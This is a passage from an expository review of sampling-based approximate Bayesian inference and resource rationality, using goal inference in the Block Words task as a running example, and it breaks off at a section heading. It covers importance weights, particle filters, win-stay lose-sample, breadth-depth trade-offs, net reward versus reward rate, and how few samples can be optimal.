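If the two samples are one "take" and one "make", their normalised weights are 0.91 and 0.09, which gives an effective sample size of 1.2. But this measure doesn't account for missed words, because it is calculated only from the words that were sampled. Two proposals are one "make" and one "fake" 12 per cent of the time. Those words have equal weights, so the effective sample size is 2, the highest possible for two samples, even though their combined posterior probability is only 0.09.

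Chatterjee and Diaconis give a starker case, a counterexample to their own check, which looks at the largest weight's share of the total. In a version with 800 words, the proposal gives every word equal probability, while the posterior puts just over half of its probability on one word and spreads the rest evenly. A hundred proposals miss that word 88 per cent of the time. When they do, all the weights are equal, so the sample looks perfect.

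### Following the evidence as it arrives

An observer usually sees an agent's moves one at a time. The simplest way to update the samples is to multiply each one's weight by the probability of each new move under that sample, but a few samples soon hold nearly all the weight. *State Estimation* (2026) states that the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of steps, which fits Chatterjee and Diaconis's result, since each informative move can add to L.

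The particle filter deals with this by moving samples to the hypotheses with the most weight. Naesseth, Lindsten and Schön trace it to the early 1990s in *Elements of Sequential Monte Carlo* (2019). In the general form, the observer proposes a set of hypotheses, reweights them after each observation, and then resamples, drawing a new set from the old one with probabilities proportional to the weights and giving every member the same weight. Many versions also add new hypotheses to the set. The observer can also merge duplicates by adding up their weights.

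Suppose the observer of the blocks starts with four samples: "take" twice, "make" and "lake". When the agent puts m on f, the normalised weights become 0.32 for each "take", 0.32 for "lake" and 0.03 for "make". Merging the duplicates gives "take" a weight of 0.65. If the observer then resamples four times, "make" disappears 88 per cent of the time, which saves effort at little risk. But "lake" also disappears 21 per cent of the time, despite its weight of 0.32.

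Then the agent moves "t" to the table instead of putting it on "ake". If this move has probability 0.5 under "lake" and 0.05 under each of the other words, "lake" becomes the most probable word, with a posterior probability of 0.69. An observer who has dropped "lake" can't recover it by reweighting, because resampling only copies hypotheses already in the set.

Two common remedies are to resample less often and to refresh the set of samples. *A review of sequential Monte Carlo methods for real-time disease modeling* (2024) notes that resampling at every step can reduce the variety of the samples, and describes resampling only when the effective sample size falls below a threshold. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) use both remedies in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*. When the effective sample size is low, their algorithm resamples and then proposes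 some replacement goals that look close to the latest state of the world. It accepts or rejects each one partly by how well it explains the observations so far. Goals that it dropped earlier can return this way. This requires the observer to remember the earlier moves and work out whether they make sense for the new goal.

### Samples and tracked hypotheses

Ten samples rarely contain ten distinct hypotheses to track. The expected number of distinct hypotheses among N independent draws is the sum, over all hypotheses, of 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the probability of drawing that hypothesis. Ten draws from the four-word posterior contain 2.6 distinct words on average, and 50 draws contain 3.8. Ten draws from the proposal contain 3.5, because the proposal spreads its probability more evenly and so more often produces words with almost no posterior probability.

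The number of draws determines how likely the observer is to miss a hypothesis. The number of distinct hypotheses determines how much the observer has to remember and, if planning for a word always gives the same result, how many words need planning. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore merge identical samples in Block Words and sum their weights, which leaves every estimate unchanged. In the 2020 algorithm, each sample includes an imagined plan as well as a goal, so two samples with the same goal may predict different next moves, and merging them would lose information.

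When the observer can calculate a word's prior and likelihood exactly, draws serve only to find words worth checking, so repeated draws of the same word add no information. For example, the products of prior and likelihood for "take" and "lake" are 0.2 and 0.05. Normalising these gives 0.8 and 0.2, however many times each word was drawn. The only error comes from the missing words, which hold 0.09 of the posterior. Adding "make" lowers the estimate for "take" to 0.75, close to the true 0.73.

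### Keeping one hypothesis until it fails

At the other extreme, an observer can track a single hypothesis. In *Win-Stay, Lose-Sample*, Bonawitz, Denison and colleagues (2014) propose that a learner keeps the current hypothesis while it predicts the evidence well and otherwise draws a new one from the updated posterior. In the version they test, the probability of keeping a hypothesis equals the likelihood of the latest observation under it. They liken the method to a particle filter with one particle.

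Although each learner holds only one hypothesis, the answers of a large group match the posterior. Suppose that before a new observation d, the share of learners holding each hypothesis h equals its current probability, P(h). The share who hold h and keep it after seeing d is P(h) × P(d | h). By Bayes' rule this equals Z × P(h | d), where Z, the sum of these products over all hypotheses, is the total share of learners who keep their hypothesis. The remaining 1 − Z draw from the new posterior, which adds (1 − Z) × P(h | d) to the share holding h and brings it to P(h | d).

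In the four-word example Z is 0.275, so 72.5 per cent of learners draw again after seeing m go on f. Bonawitz and colleagues also describe a rule that requires fewer draws, in which a learner always keeps a hypothesis if no other gives the observation a higher probability. Under this rule only 45 per cent would draw again in the example, but the learner has to know how probable the rival hypotheses make the observation. Both rules still require an occasional draw from the posterior based on all the evidence so far, so the learner faces that hard problem less often but doesn't solve it.

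Learners who use this method should change their minds less often than learners who draw a new sample each time. In one experiment, 36 preschoolers and 60 adults guessed which coloured blocks would make others light up, saw one pair of blocks collide and guessed again. Of the 20 adults whose first guess fitted what they saw, 3 (15 per cent) changed it, whereas independent sampling predicted 62 per cent. Of the 15 children whose first guess fitted, 2 (13 per cent) changed it, against a prediction of 42 per cent. Strictly, the method predicts that none of them would switch, and Bonawitz and colleagues suggest that participants forgot or didn't believe that the blocks were perfectly reliable.

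A second experiment used evidence that was only probabilistic. Red blocks had started a toy helicopter five times in six, green blocks three times in six and blue blocks once in six. Participants then watched a block of unknown colour succeed or fail four times and guessed its colour after each trial. Win-stay, lose-sample fitted the adults better than independent draws did. Independent draws fitted the children better, but neither model fitted the children well. The researchers suspected that children took repeated questions from the same adult as a hint that they were wrong. When a new experimenter asked each time, win-stay, lose-sample fitted the children better too. This supports the explanation, although the comparison is between two separate groups of 40 children.

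The learners evidently remembered more than their current guess. In a follow-up with 20 adults, the block worked eight times in a row and then failed twice, and more than 90 per cent of them still answered "red". A version of the method that redraws using only the last two observations could not explain this.

### Breadth against depth

With limited capacity, an observer also has to decide whether to examine many hypotheses briefly or a few thoroughly. Moreno-Bote, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues (2020), in *Heuristics and optimal solutions to the breadth–depth dilemma*, analyse a related choice. A decision maker has C samples to divide among many options, each with an unknown probability of success. Each sample is one trial of an option, and it either succeeds or fails. The decision maker has to allocate all the samples before seeing any results, and then picks the option that looks best.

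When every success probability is equally likely beforehand and each of M options gets L trials (L here is a number of trials, not the divergence), the expected success probability of the chosen option is

1 − [1^M + 2^M + … + (L + 1)^M] ÷ [(L + 1)^M × (L + 2)].

With four trials, trying four options once each gives an expected value of 0.65, while trying two options twice each gives 0.61. With ten trials, trying ten options once each gives 0.67, while trying five options twice each gives 0.72. Trying more options once each can never raise the expected value above two-thirds, because that is the best estimate of an option's success probability after a single success. Dividing a hundred trials equally among ten options gives 0.87.

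When capacity (the number of trials available) is small, it is best to use each trial on a different option. This changes abruptly at a capacity of about 5 when all success probabilities are equally likely, 3 when good options are common, and around 10 when they are rare. Above that point, the best number of options grows roughly as the square root of capacity, and somewhat faster when good options are rare. A decision maker with 100 trials should try about 10 of 100 available options. Allowing unequal numbers of trials per option improves the expected reward by at most about 10 per cent. If the decision maker can see interim results, it is better to start with many options and then concentrate on those doing well, but the square-root rule still comes within 9 per cent of the best such strategy.

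How far this applies to goal inference depends on whether checking a goal gives a noisy result. If the observer can calculate the likelihood of a word exactly, checking it again adds nothing, so the observer should use all the capacity on different words. Checking the same goal repeatedly becomes useful when the imagined planner behaves randomly, as in the 2020 algorithm, because one simulated plan may be a poor guide to how well the goal explains the moves. The analysis also treats all options as equal at the start, whereas some words come to mind more readily than others. Moreno-Bote and colleagues expect that a decision maker who already knows which options are more promising should sample even fewer options.

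## Scoring an approximation against exact inference

An observer who can stop sampling at any point has to decide whether each extra sample is worth the effort. This requires a score that combines the quality of the answer with the effort spent reaching it, and the choice of score can determine which method ranks best.

### Resource rationality and its history

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, define the resource-rational mind as the one that achieves the highest expected utility over a lifetime, among all the minds that a given brain could run. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is for the agent. Nobody can search through every possible mind, so they also define the best method for a single decision or inference. Among the methods the brain can execute, it is the one that maximises

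E[utility of the result] − E[cost of the time and mental resources used],

where E stands for the average over everything that might happen, weighted by probability. The cost is an opportunity cost, because time and attention spent on one problem are not available for the next. A final version replaces the true environment with what the agent has been able to learn about it, so a resource-rational method can still fail in unfamiliar surroundings.

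Lieder and Griffiths suppose that evolution, development and learning have mostly solved this maximisation already and left people with simple rules, so people don't have to solve it in their heads. The standard applies to a rule's average performance over all the situations the person meets, so one hasty decision doesn't show that the rule fails. They use the definition to generate hypotheses about mental processes and don't claim that people fully meet it.

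The statistician I. J. Good had described something similar in 1971, which he called type II rationality: maximising expected utility "taking into account deliberation costs". Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, point out a difficulty with it. Finding the best way to deliberate about a problem is itself a computation, and often a harder one than the original problem. In 1987 the computer scientist Eric Horvitz used the term "bounded optimality" for making the best use of computation, given the problems an agent expects and its limited resources for reasoning. Russell and Subramanian made this precise by optimising over programs instead of individual deliberations. For a machine M and a set of environments E, the bounded-optimal program is the program l that maximises

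V(l, M, E),

the expected utility of running l on M in those environments.

They illustrate the difference with chess. A program that always works out the right move might take 10⁵⁰ times too long. But a computer with eight megabytes of program memory can hold only a finite number of programs, and at least one of them has the best expected results under tournament conditions. A bounded-optimal program therefore always exists, though finding it may be very hard.

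In *Rational Use of Cognitive Resources*, Griffiths, Lieder and Goodman (2015) turned the idea into a procedure for psychologists. The researcher describes the ideal solution, ignoring effort, then proposes a family of algorithms and the computational resources each one uses, finds the algorithm with the best trade-off between accuracy and resources, and compares its predictions with people's behaviour. In goal inference, the ideal solution is the posterior over goals.

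### What the score needs

To calculate the score, a researcher must specify the task, the payoff for each possible answer, the available algorithms and the penalty for each operation. In Block Words, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compare the accuracy of exact inference, weighted samples and proposal-only guessing, measured by the probability each method gives to the true word.

If a correct inference is worth R, each sample costs c, and N samples achieve accuracy A(N), the net reward is

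R × A(N) − c × N.

Dividing by R doesn't change which N is best, and it leaves

A(N) − (c ÷ R) × N.

The cost ratio is c ÷ R. Multiplying R, the value of a right answer, by ten has the same effect on the choice of N as dividing c, the cost of each sample, by ten. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore plot each method's net reward against the cost ratio, without needing to know c or R separately. Their sampling model had a higher net reward than exact inference, which had to track far more hypotheses.

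Bates, Sims and Jacobs object that resource rationality doesn't limit what can count as a constraint, so models of different abilities often have constraints with nothing in common. The psychologist Dobromir Rahnev adds that a researcher who keeps trying new constraints can usually find some that make behaviour look nearly rational. Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues agree that researchers can't use resource rationality to determine the constraints, only to choose between models that share them, but they consider sampling an especially convincing constraint. Lieder and Griffiths reply that researchers have to ground their constraints in evidence or test them. This answers the objection only if the evidence for a constraint is separate from the behaviour the model is meant to explain.

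### Net reward, reward rate and fixed budgets

Net reward is one of several ways to combine reward and cost. If problems keep coming, an observer may prefer to maximise the reward rate:

R × A ÷ (thinking time + time until the next problem).

An observer with a deadline may simply want the highest accuracy achievable within a time budget T:

the largest A among methods that take no longer than T.

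These scores can disagree. In the invented case below, a correct answer earns 10 pence.

| Method | Thinking time | Chance of being right | Average reward | Net reward if a second costs 0.1 pence | Reward per second with 2 seconds between problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 1 second | 50% | 5 pence | 4.9 pence | 1.67 pence |
| Small sample | 5 seconds | 70% | 7 pence | 6.5 pence | 1.00 pence |
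| Exact inference | 60 seconds | 80% | 8 pence | 2.0 pence | 0.13 pence |

The small sample has the highest net reward, and guessing has the highest reward rate. Exact inference is best for an observer who has a minute available and no other use for that time.

The method with the highest reward rate also maximises net reward when time is priced at the highest rate the observer could earn. Here that price is 1.67 pence a second, which is what guessing earns. Counting the gap between problems, guessing then has a net reward of exactly zero, while the small sample loses 4.7 pence and exact inference loses 95.

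A fixed budget also corresponds to a price. Slides from the Gershman Lab, a computational cognitive science group at Harvard, show that maximising utility under a capacity limit C is equivalent to maximising

utility − λ × cost,

where λ is the extra utility that a slightly larger capacity would bring. A tight limit usually means a high λ.

This equivalence needs steadily diminishing returns, and real methods don't always provide them. In Block Words, the sampling model's average accuracy was 0.153 with 2 samples, 0.163 with 5 and 0.183 with 10. An observer who can afford at most five samples should choose five over two, but no price per sample makes five the best choice. If each sample costs less than 0.375 per cent of the reward, ten samples are better than five, and if it costs more, two are better. (The differences in accuracy are small and may partly be noise.)

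Russell and Subramanian consider an agent with a set of decision procedures, each with a known running time and quality. With a known deadline, the agent should run the single best procedure that finishes in time. If each second instead reduces the value of the answer by a fixed amount, it should run the single procedure with the highest quality after subtracting that loss. If the deadline is uncertain, it may do better by preparing a rough answer early. Suppose three procedures with qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 take 2, 5 and 7 seconds, and the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time in the next 10 seconds. The best procedure alone scores 0.21 on average, because it finishes in time only three times in ten. Running all three in order scores 0.25, as does running the middle one alone. Uncertain deadlines favour sampling, because an observer has a provisional answer after the first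 sample and can improve it until interrupted.

### Charging for a change of belief

A different kind of score charges for the change in the observer's beliefs instead of time. Zhu, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Computation-Limited Bayesian Updating*, consider an observer who starts from the prior P(h), sees evidence d and ends up with beliefs q(h). The observer wants q to be close to the posterior, but moving away from the prior takes computation. Both distances are Kullback–Leibler divergences, like L in the previous section:

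D(q‖p) = the sum of q(h) × ln[q(h) ÷ p(h)] over every hypothesis h.

The observer chooses q to minimise

D(q‖posterior) + λ × D(q‖prior),

where λ is the price of changing beliefs by one unit of divergence.

Writing out the two divergences as a single sum gives

the sum of q(h) × [(1 + λ) × ln q(h) − ln P(h | d) − λ × ln P(h)].

Taking out the factor 1 + λ turns this into

(1 + λ) × the sum of q(h) × ln[q(h) ÷ m(h)],

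where

m(h) = P(h | d)^(1/(1+λ)) × P(h)^(λ/(1+λ)).

The function m is a weighted geometric average of the posterior and the prior. Its values add up to a number Z, usually below 1, so the observer has to divide them by Z to get probabilities. The expression equals (1 + λ) times the divergence of q from m ÷ Z, plus a constant that doesn't depend on q. A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best choice is q(h) = m(h) ÷ Z.

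By Bayes' rule, the posterior is proportional to P(h) × P(d | h). Substituting this into m gives the prior a total exponent of 1/(1+λ) + λ/(1+λ), which is 1, so

q(h) is proportional to P(h) × P(d | h)^(1/(1+λ)).

This is Bayes' rule with a weakened likelihood. When λ is zero it gives the posterior, and as λ grows the observer stays closer to the prior. The prior keeps its full weight, so the cost affects only how the observer uses the evidence. Zhu and colleagues propose this to explain conservatism, the tendency of people in experiments to revise their beliefs too little.

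The table applies the formula to the four-word example.

| Word | Posterior (λ = 0) | λ = 1 | λ = 3 | Prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| take | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.4 |
| make | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.3 |
| fake | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.2 |
| lake | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.1 |

When λ is 1 the exponent is one half, so the observer uses the square roots of the likelihoods.

A constant λ gives the same exponent whatever the evidence, but a fixed limit on divergence from the prior doesn't. Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely beforehand and the observer's beliefs can diverge from the prior by at most 0.1, so the probability of either hypothesis can rise no higher than 0.72. If the evidence favours one hypothesis by 3 to 1, its posterior is 0.75 and the observer nearly reaches it, with an exponent of 0.86. If the evidence favours it by 9 to 1, the posterior is 0.9, but the observer stops at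 0.72, with an exponent of 0.43. In simulations with a fixed amount of computation, Zhu and colleagues also find that the weight on the likelihood falls as the evidence becomes more informative.

Weighted sampling can produce the same pattern. The observer in the previous section who draws two weighted proposals gives "take" an average probability of 0.564. The formula gives exactly the same average beliefs for all four words when λ is about 1.65. With ten proposals, the matching λ is about 0.09. The match is exact because the example has only two different likelihoods and the proposal equals the prior. It holds only for the average over many runs, since single runs differ widely and the formula gives a fixed result. *Computation-Limited Bayesian Updating* (2025), the journal version of the analysis, likewise reports predictions consistent with several models of approximate Bayesian inference.

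Zhu and colleagues argue that their rule approximates any algorithm that moves beliefs further the more it computes. But when the proposal differs from the prior, as it usually does in Block Words, an observer who takes few samples ends up near the proposal, not the prior. The cost term also depends only on the initial and final beliefs. It would be almost zero for an observer who simulated the planning behind 800 words and hardly changed their beliefs, although the planning takes most of the computation. Applying the formula exactly takes as much planning as exact inference, because it uses the likelihood of every hypothesis.

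The result also depends on how the score measures distance, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the Kullback–Leibler divergence may be the wrong measure. It isn't symmetric, so D(q‖p) and D(p‖q) generally differ. If the score uses D(posterior‖q) + λ × D(prior‖q) instead, the best beliefs are an ordinary weighted average:

q(h) = [P(h | d) + λ × P(h)] ÷ (1 + λ).

If the evidence rules out a hypothesis completely, the first rule gives it zero probability, but this one leaves it with part of its prior probability.

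*Biases and Variability from Costly Bayesian Inference* compares two other costs for an observer who infers the bias of a coin from a series of flips. It reports that a cost on precision makes the observer overestimate small probabilities on average and remember only a limited part of the past, while a cost on unpredictability makes the observer underestimate small probabilities, with a bias that stays fixed. A researcher who attributes an error to costly inference therefore also has to justify the particular cost they assume.

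### When variance costs reward

The value-of-computation formula of Griffiths and colleagues defines a computation's value as the expected reward of the best action under the resulting beliefs, minus the computation's cost. The formula works only if those beliefs are sound. An observer who draws the single sample "make" and treats it as certain would expect the full reward, although "make" has a posterior probability of only 0.05. To score an approximation fairly, the researcher has to average its rewards using the exact posterior.

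Suppose that, given the evidence, the neighbour with the ladder is going to the gutters with probability 0.8 and to the apple tree with probability 0.2. An exact observer reports these probabilities. Another observer draws N samples from the posterior and reports the share of samples for each goal.

If the reward equals the probability the observer gave to the true goal, the exact observer earns 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average. An observer with one sample gives all the probability to one goal. This is the gutters 80 per cent of the time, which then earns 0.8 on average, and the apple tree 20 per cent of the time, which earns 0.2. The average is again 0.68. Under this payoff the expected reward is

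the sum of P(h | d) × E[q(h)] over every h,

which depends only on the average of the estimates. Variance makes no difference to it, so an unbiased noisy estimate earns as much as the exact posterior.

Bias still lowers the score. In the four-word example, the exact posterior scores 0.57 under this payoff and the proposal scores 0.33. The observer with two weighted proposals scores 0.45 and the one with ten scores 0.56. These shortfalls from the exact posterior come entirely from the pull towards the proposal.

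If the observer has to name one goal and earns 1 for being right, the exact observer always names the gutters and earns 0.8 on average. The observer with one sample names the apple tree a fifth of the time and earns 0.68 on average. With two hypotheses, if the likelier one has probability p, relying on one sample lowers the average reward by (2p − 1)(1 − p). This loss is largest at p = 0.75, where it is one eighth of the reward for a correct answer. It is zero when the goals are equally likely, because either answer is as good, and when one goal is certain, because the sample is always right.

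A payoff can also be curved. Let the reward be 1 − (1 − q)², where q is the probability given to the true goal. If an observer gives the gutters a probability of g, the expected reward is

0.84 − (g − 0.8)².

Averaged over many runs, the squared term is the variance of the estimate plus its squared bias. For N samples from the posterior, the variance is 0.16 ÷ N, so the observer loses exactly that much compared with exact inference.

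| Observer | Reward equals the probability given to the true goal | Reward of 1 for naming the true goal | Curved reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 sample | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 3 samples | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| 9 samples | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Exact inference | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.84 |

(The observers with 3 and 9 samples name the goal that turns up most often.)

A logarithmic payoff, ln q, curves much more sharply. If every sample is "gutters" and the neighbour goes to the apple tree, q is zero and the loss is infinite. Ten samples all agree on the gutters 11 per cent of the time, and any finite number could, so no finite number is safe unless the observer always gives the other goal some probability. Variance in q lowers the expected payoff only when the payoff curves downwards, as these two do. With a reward of q², which curves upwards, one sample would earn 0.68 on average and the exact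 posterior only 0.52.

The linear payoff also understates the value of exact inference, because an observer who knows the posterior can do better than report it. Giving the gutters a probability of 1 earns 0.8 instead of 0.68. This matters for Block Words, where participants could list several words and earned 10 cents divided by the number of guesses if one of them was right. With the posterior of the four-word example, listing only "take" earns 7.3 cents on average, while listing "take" and "lake" earns 4.5. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' measure of accuracy is also linear. A reward proportional to it would not reflect the benefit of zero variance in exact inference, but a payoff for naming the single best word would.

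### Do sampling models optimise a score?

In a commentary published with Lieder and Griffiths's article, Wei Ji Ma and the economist Michael Woodford question whether models with a finite number of samples belong in this framework. They accept that samples can represent a limited resource, but find it unclear whether such models maximise a combination of performance and resource cost. A modeller can choose a small N and show that the resulting errors resemble human errors without establishing that this N is the best one.

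Lieder and Griffiths reply with three examples. The first is Vul and colleagues' analysis of how many samples to draw before a decision, in which the number of samples maximises expected performance minus the cost of time. Lieder and Griffiths elsewhere describe this analysis as maximising the reward rate, which is equivalent if the cost per unit of time equals the best achievable reward rate. The second is a model of anchoring, in which a person starts from an initial guess and adjusts it step by step. The number of adjustments maximises expected reward minus the opportunity cost of time. Both models meet Ma and Woodford's requirement.

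The third example is utility-weighted sampling, a model of decisions under risk in which people focus most on the most important possible outcomes. It maximises performance with a fixed number of samples, N. Lieder and Griffiths correctly call this a special case of their score in which every method has the same computational cost, but this means that cost doesn't affect the choice between methods. The model explains which outcomes people should consider given N, but it doesn't explain the value of N.

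Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' model of Block Words is closer to the third example. They tried 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 samples, and chose 2 because its answers were closest to participants'. They calculated the net reward of the methods separately. Given the accuracies above, two samples give a higher net reward than ten only if each sample costs more than 0.375 per cent of the reward for a correct inference. The fitted N could therefore be resource-rational, but showing this requires an independent estimate of the cost per sample.

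Changing the stakes would help distinguish the two kinds of model. If people choose N by weighing reward against cost, they should take more samples when a right answer becomes more valuable, at least when another sample would improve the answer enough. If N is a fixed capacity, higher stakes should leave it unchanged. Ma and Woodford draw the same distinction for limited resources in general, noting that a hard limit and an increasing cost lead to different predictions about what happens when the environment changes.

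## How few samples can be optimal

People in experiments often seem to decide after considering only one or two hypotheses, and Vul and colleagues argue that this can be the best use of their time. They start with research on category learning by Noah Goodman and others, which found that the share of people who put each object in a category almost exactly matched the predictions of a Bayesian model that averages over every possible rule. But individuals' answers to seven test objects suggested that each person had picked one or a few rules and applied them throughout.

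A single sample gives a very poor estimate of a probability. Jacob Bernoulli thought it would take more than 25,000 trials to be "morally certain" of the probability of an event with two outcomes. An observer who only has to choose between two options can manage with far fewer.

### Choosing between two options

Suppose that exactly one of two options is right, and that the posterior gives the better one a probability of p. An exact observer picks the better option and is right with probability p. A sampling observer draws k samples from the posterior and picks the option that most of them favour. If k is odd, the chance that the majority favours the better option is

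q = the sum of [k! ÷ (x! × (k − x)!)] × p^x × (1 − p)^(k−x) over every x greater than k/2.

For three samples this is p³ + 3p²(1 − p). The better option can still turn out wrong, so the observer's accuracy is

q × p + (1 − q) × (1 − p).

When p is 0.7, one sample favours the better option 70 per cent of the time, which gives an accuracy of 0.58. With three samples, q is 0.784 and the accuracy is 0.614. With 11 samples, q is 0.922 and the accuracy is 0.669, about three percentage points below the exact observer's 0.7. An even number of samples is never worth drawing, because ties cancel the benefit of the extra sample.

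A random guess is right half the time, so exact inference improves on it by p − ½. One sample achieves a fraction 2p − 1 of that improvement, which is 40 per cent when p is 0.7 and 90 per cent when p is 0.95. The first sample therefore does best on the choices where there is most to gain. Vul and colleagues assume that the observer doesn't know p and that every value from ½ to 1 is equally likely. Averaged over those values, the accuracy is 0.5 for a guess and 0.75 for exact inference, and for an odd number of samples it is

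¾ − 1 ÷ [4 × (k + 2)].

One sample gives an average accuracy of 0.667, two-thirds of the way from guessing to exact inference, and the next two samples add only 0.033. Vul and colleagues say the first sample gives the vast majority of the accuracy, which is a slight overstatement on average and wrong for choices near p = 0.7.

### When each sample delays the next decision

The only cost in the analysis is time, and the score is the reward rate. The optimal number of samples depends on the ratio of the time it takes to act to the time it takes to draw one sample. The table shows an invented case where acting takes 2 seconds and each sample takes 0.4 seconds, a ratio of 5.

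| Samples | Accuracy when p = 0.7 | Average accuracy | Decisions per hour | Points per hour if errors cost 1 | Points per hour if errors cost nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1,800 | 0 | 900 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 1,500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 1,125 | 450 | 788 |
| 11 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 563 | 260 | 411 |

The observer who draws 11 samples is right more often than any other in the table but earns about half as much as the observer who draws one.

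When the loss from an error equals the gain from a success, Vul and colleagues find that one sample is best at any ratio below 10. By the formula for average accuracy, the switch to three samples comes at exactly 9. More generally, k + 2 samples are better than k once the ratio passes (k + 2)², so five samples become best at 25 and seven at 49. The best number of samples therefore grows only as the square root of the ratio.

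If errors carry no penalty, guessing is hard to beat. When the ratio of action time to sample time is 1, taking one sample doubles the time per decision, so even perfect accuracy would earn no more per unit of time than guessing. Vul and colleagues put the ratio at which sampling becomes worthwhile at 2 or more. By the formula, one sample matches guessing at a ratio of 3 and remains the best choice up to 39.

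They consider ratios near 10 reasonable for laboratory tasks, where a trial lasts a few seconds and considering a hypothesis might take a few hundred milliseconds, though they call this speculation. At a ratio of 10 with penalties for errors, drawing three samples earns only 1.5 per cent more than drawing one. This small difference depends on the mix of easy and hard choices. If every choice had p = 0.7, five samples would be optimal at that ratio and would earn nearly a quarter more than one.

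### Stopping when the samples agree

An observer who plans to draw five samples can stop if the first three agree, because the other two can't change the majority. One rule of this kind stops as soon as one option leads by T samples. The chance that it picks the better option is

p^T ÷ [p^T + (1 − p)^T].

When p is 0.7, sampling until one option leads by two samples gives a chance of 0.845 and takes 3.4 samples on average, while always taking five samples gives a chance of 0.837. Another rule is to stop when either option has T samples in its favour.

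Vul and colleagues find that such rules, with the best thresholds, use about as many samples on average as the best fixed plan. They earn noticeably more only when each sample takes little time. If the best fixed plan is a single sample, stopping early cannot reduce the number of samples.

Adaptive stopping can change which source of samples is best. In an example from *Ranking Experiments under Sequential Sampling* (2026), a decision maker buys labels either from a crowd, which is right three times in four, or from experts. If she always buys 20 labels, the crowd leads to fewer errors. If she stops once the evidence is strong enough, and buys 20 on average, the experts do better, with an error rate of 0.0005 per cent against 0.0017 per cent for the crowd. Her samples are evidence from the world, while an observer who samples hypotheses is only thinking, but the mathematics of the two problems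 is nearly the same.

### More options, and answers on a scale

For choices among 4, 8, 16 and 32 options, Vul and colleagues consider only the case without penalties, because penalties could make the average reward negative, and the observer would then do better to stall. One sample is again best over a wide range of sampling times. As sampling gets faster, the best number of samples rises more quickly when there are more options, and it reaches 75 within the range they tested.

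One sample leaves more to gain when there are many options. If all sets of posterior probabilities for n options are equally likely, a choice based on one sample is right with probability 2 ÷ (n + 1) on average. With 32 options that is 0.061, nearly double the 0.031 of a random guess, so the first sample is easily worth drawing. But exact inference would be right with probability 0.127, so the first sample provides less than a third of the possible improvement over guessing, compared with two-thirds when there are two options.

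These results fit the Hick–Hyman law, an old finding that people's response time grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of options:

response time = a + b × log₂(n + 1).

Here a is the time the movement takes and b is a constant. In the simulations, the best number of samples grows with the number of options in the same way, so b would measure how long a sample takes. An earlier explanation assumed that people slow down to keep their accuracy constant. In the sampling account, accuracy can fall as the number of options grows, as it does in experiments where people set their own pace. Several other models also produce the law, so the fit is only modest support for sampling.

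*Optimal allocation of finite sampling capacity in accumulator models* (2021) studies a related problem, in which a decision maker divides a fixed amount of sampling time among many options. When that time is short, the decision maker does best by sampling exactly five of them. Each option needs its own samples in this problem, whereas in the analysis of Vul and colleagues a sample is a whole possible state of the world, so one sample is enough to pick an option.

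Some answers lie on a scale, such as how long to wait for a late friend. In this case Vul and colleagues let the reward fall away from the right answer in a bell curve of width σ_U, and assume a bell-shaped posterior of width σ_P. An observer who answers with the average of k samples then earns, as a fraction of the maximum reward,

σ_U ÷ √(σ_U² + σ_P² × (1 + 1/k))

on average. They report that one sample is best if ten or fewer samples would double the time per decision. When samples are very cheap the best number can reach 70, but only for tasks of middling difficulty. They compare the extremes to throwing a ball of paper into a bin an inch below your hand, or into one on the ground from the top of the Empire State Building. Aiming carefully is pointless in both cases.

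The formula gives the same result for the easy throw, but for the hard throw the result depends on how performance is scored. If each sample subtracts a fixed amount from the score, careful aim adds too little reward to make up for it. If the score is the reward rate, the proportional gain matters instead, and averaging many samples raises the reward by up to 41 per cent however wide the posterior is. If acting takes 100 times as long as sampling, taking seven samples on a very hard task gives a reward rate about 25 per cent higher than taking one.

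### Is two samples still Bayesian?

Vul and colleagues are partly replying to *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition* (Mozer, Pashler and Homaei, 2008). Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum had asked people to predict, for example, how long a man who is now 18 will live, or how long a poem is if someone quotes its fifth line. The median answers were close to those of a Bayesian model that used the real distributions. Mozer and colleagues simulated people who remember only two examples of each kind of event. These simulated people discard any example smaller than the current value and answer with the smallest one left. If none is left, they add 30 per cent to the current value.

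This rule fitted the medians better than the Bayesian model in six of eight domains. Mozer and colleagues concluded that the accuracy may come from averaging over a crowd of poorly informed individuals. If the data had required about 20 samples per person, they would have considered the sampling account much the same as the Bayesian one, but with two samples, they held that the accounts "have to be viewed as qualitatively distinct".

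Vul and colleagues answer that someone who draws one sample from the posterior, and stops because a second isn't worth the effort, is still approximating Bayesian inference. This reply is convincing only if the samples come from the posterior, and the simulated people have no posterior to draw from, only two memories and a rule of thumb.

In *The Wisdom of Individuals*, Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish (2009) tested which account better fits people's answers. They asked each person a series of questions about the same kind of quantity, choosing the value in each new question at random between zero and the person's previous answer. If people sample from the posterior, their answers should eventually follow the same distribution as their prior beliefs, wherever the series started. Under the two-memory rule, someone who remembers only a 90-minute film and a 120-minute one will sooner or later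 answer 90. From then on no question can exceed 90, so the answer never changes again. The results fitted the Bayesian prediction and contradicted the two-memory rule.

The experiment supports the view that individuals have rich knowledge, but it does not show how many samples each answer uses. Mozer and colleagues also warned that, with the right assumptions, almost any heuristic can count as Bayesian. A sampling theory avoids this problem only if it specifies where the samples come from and how many there are.

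### What the argument assumes

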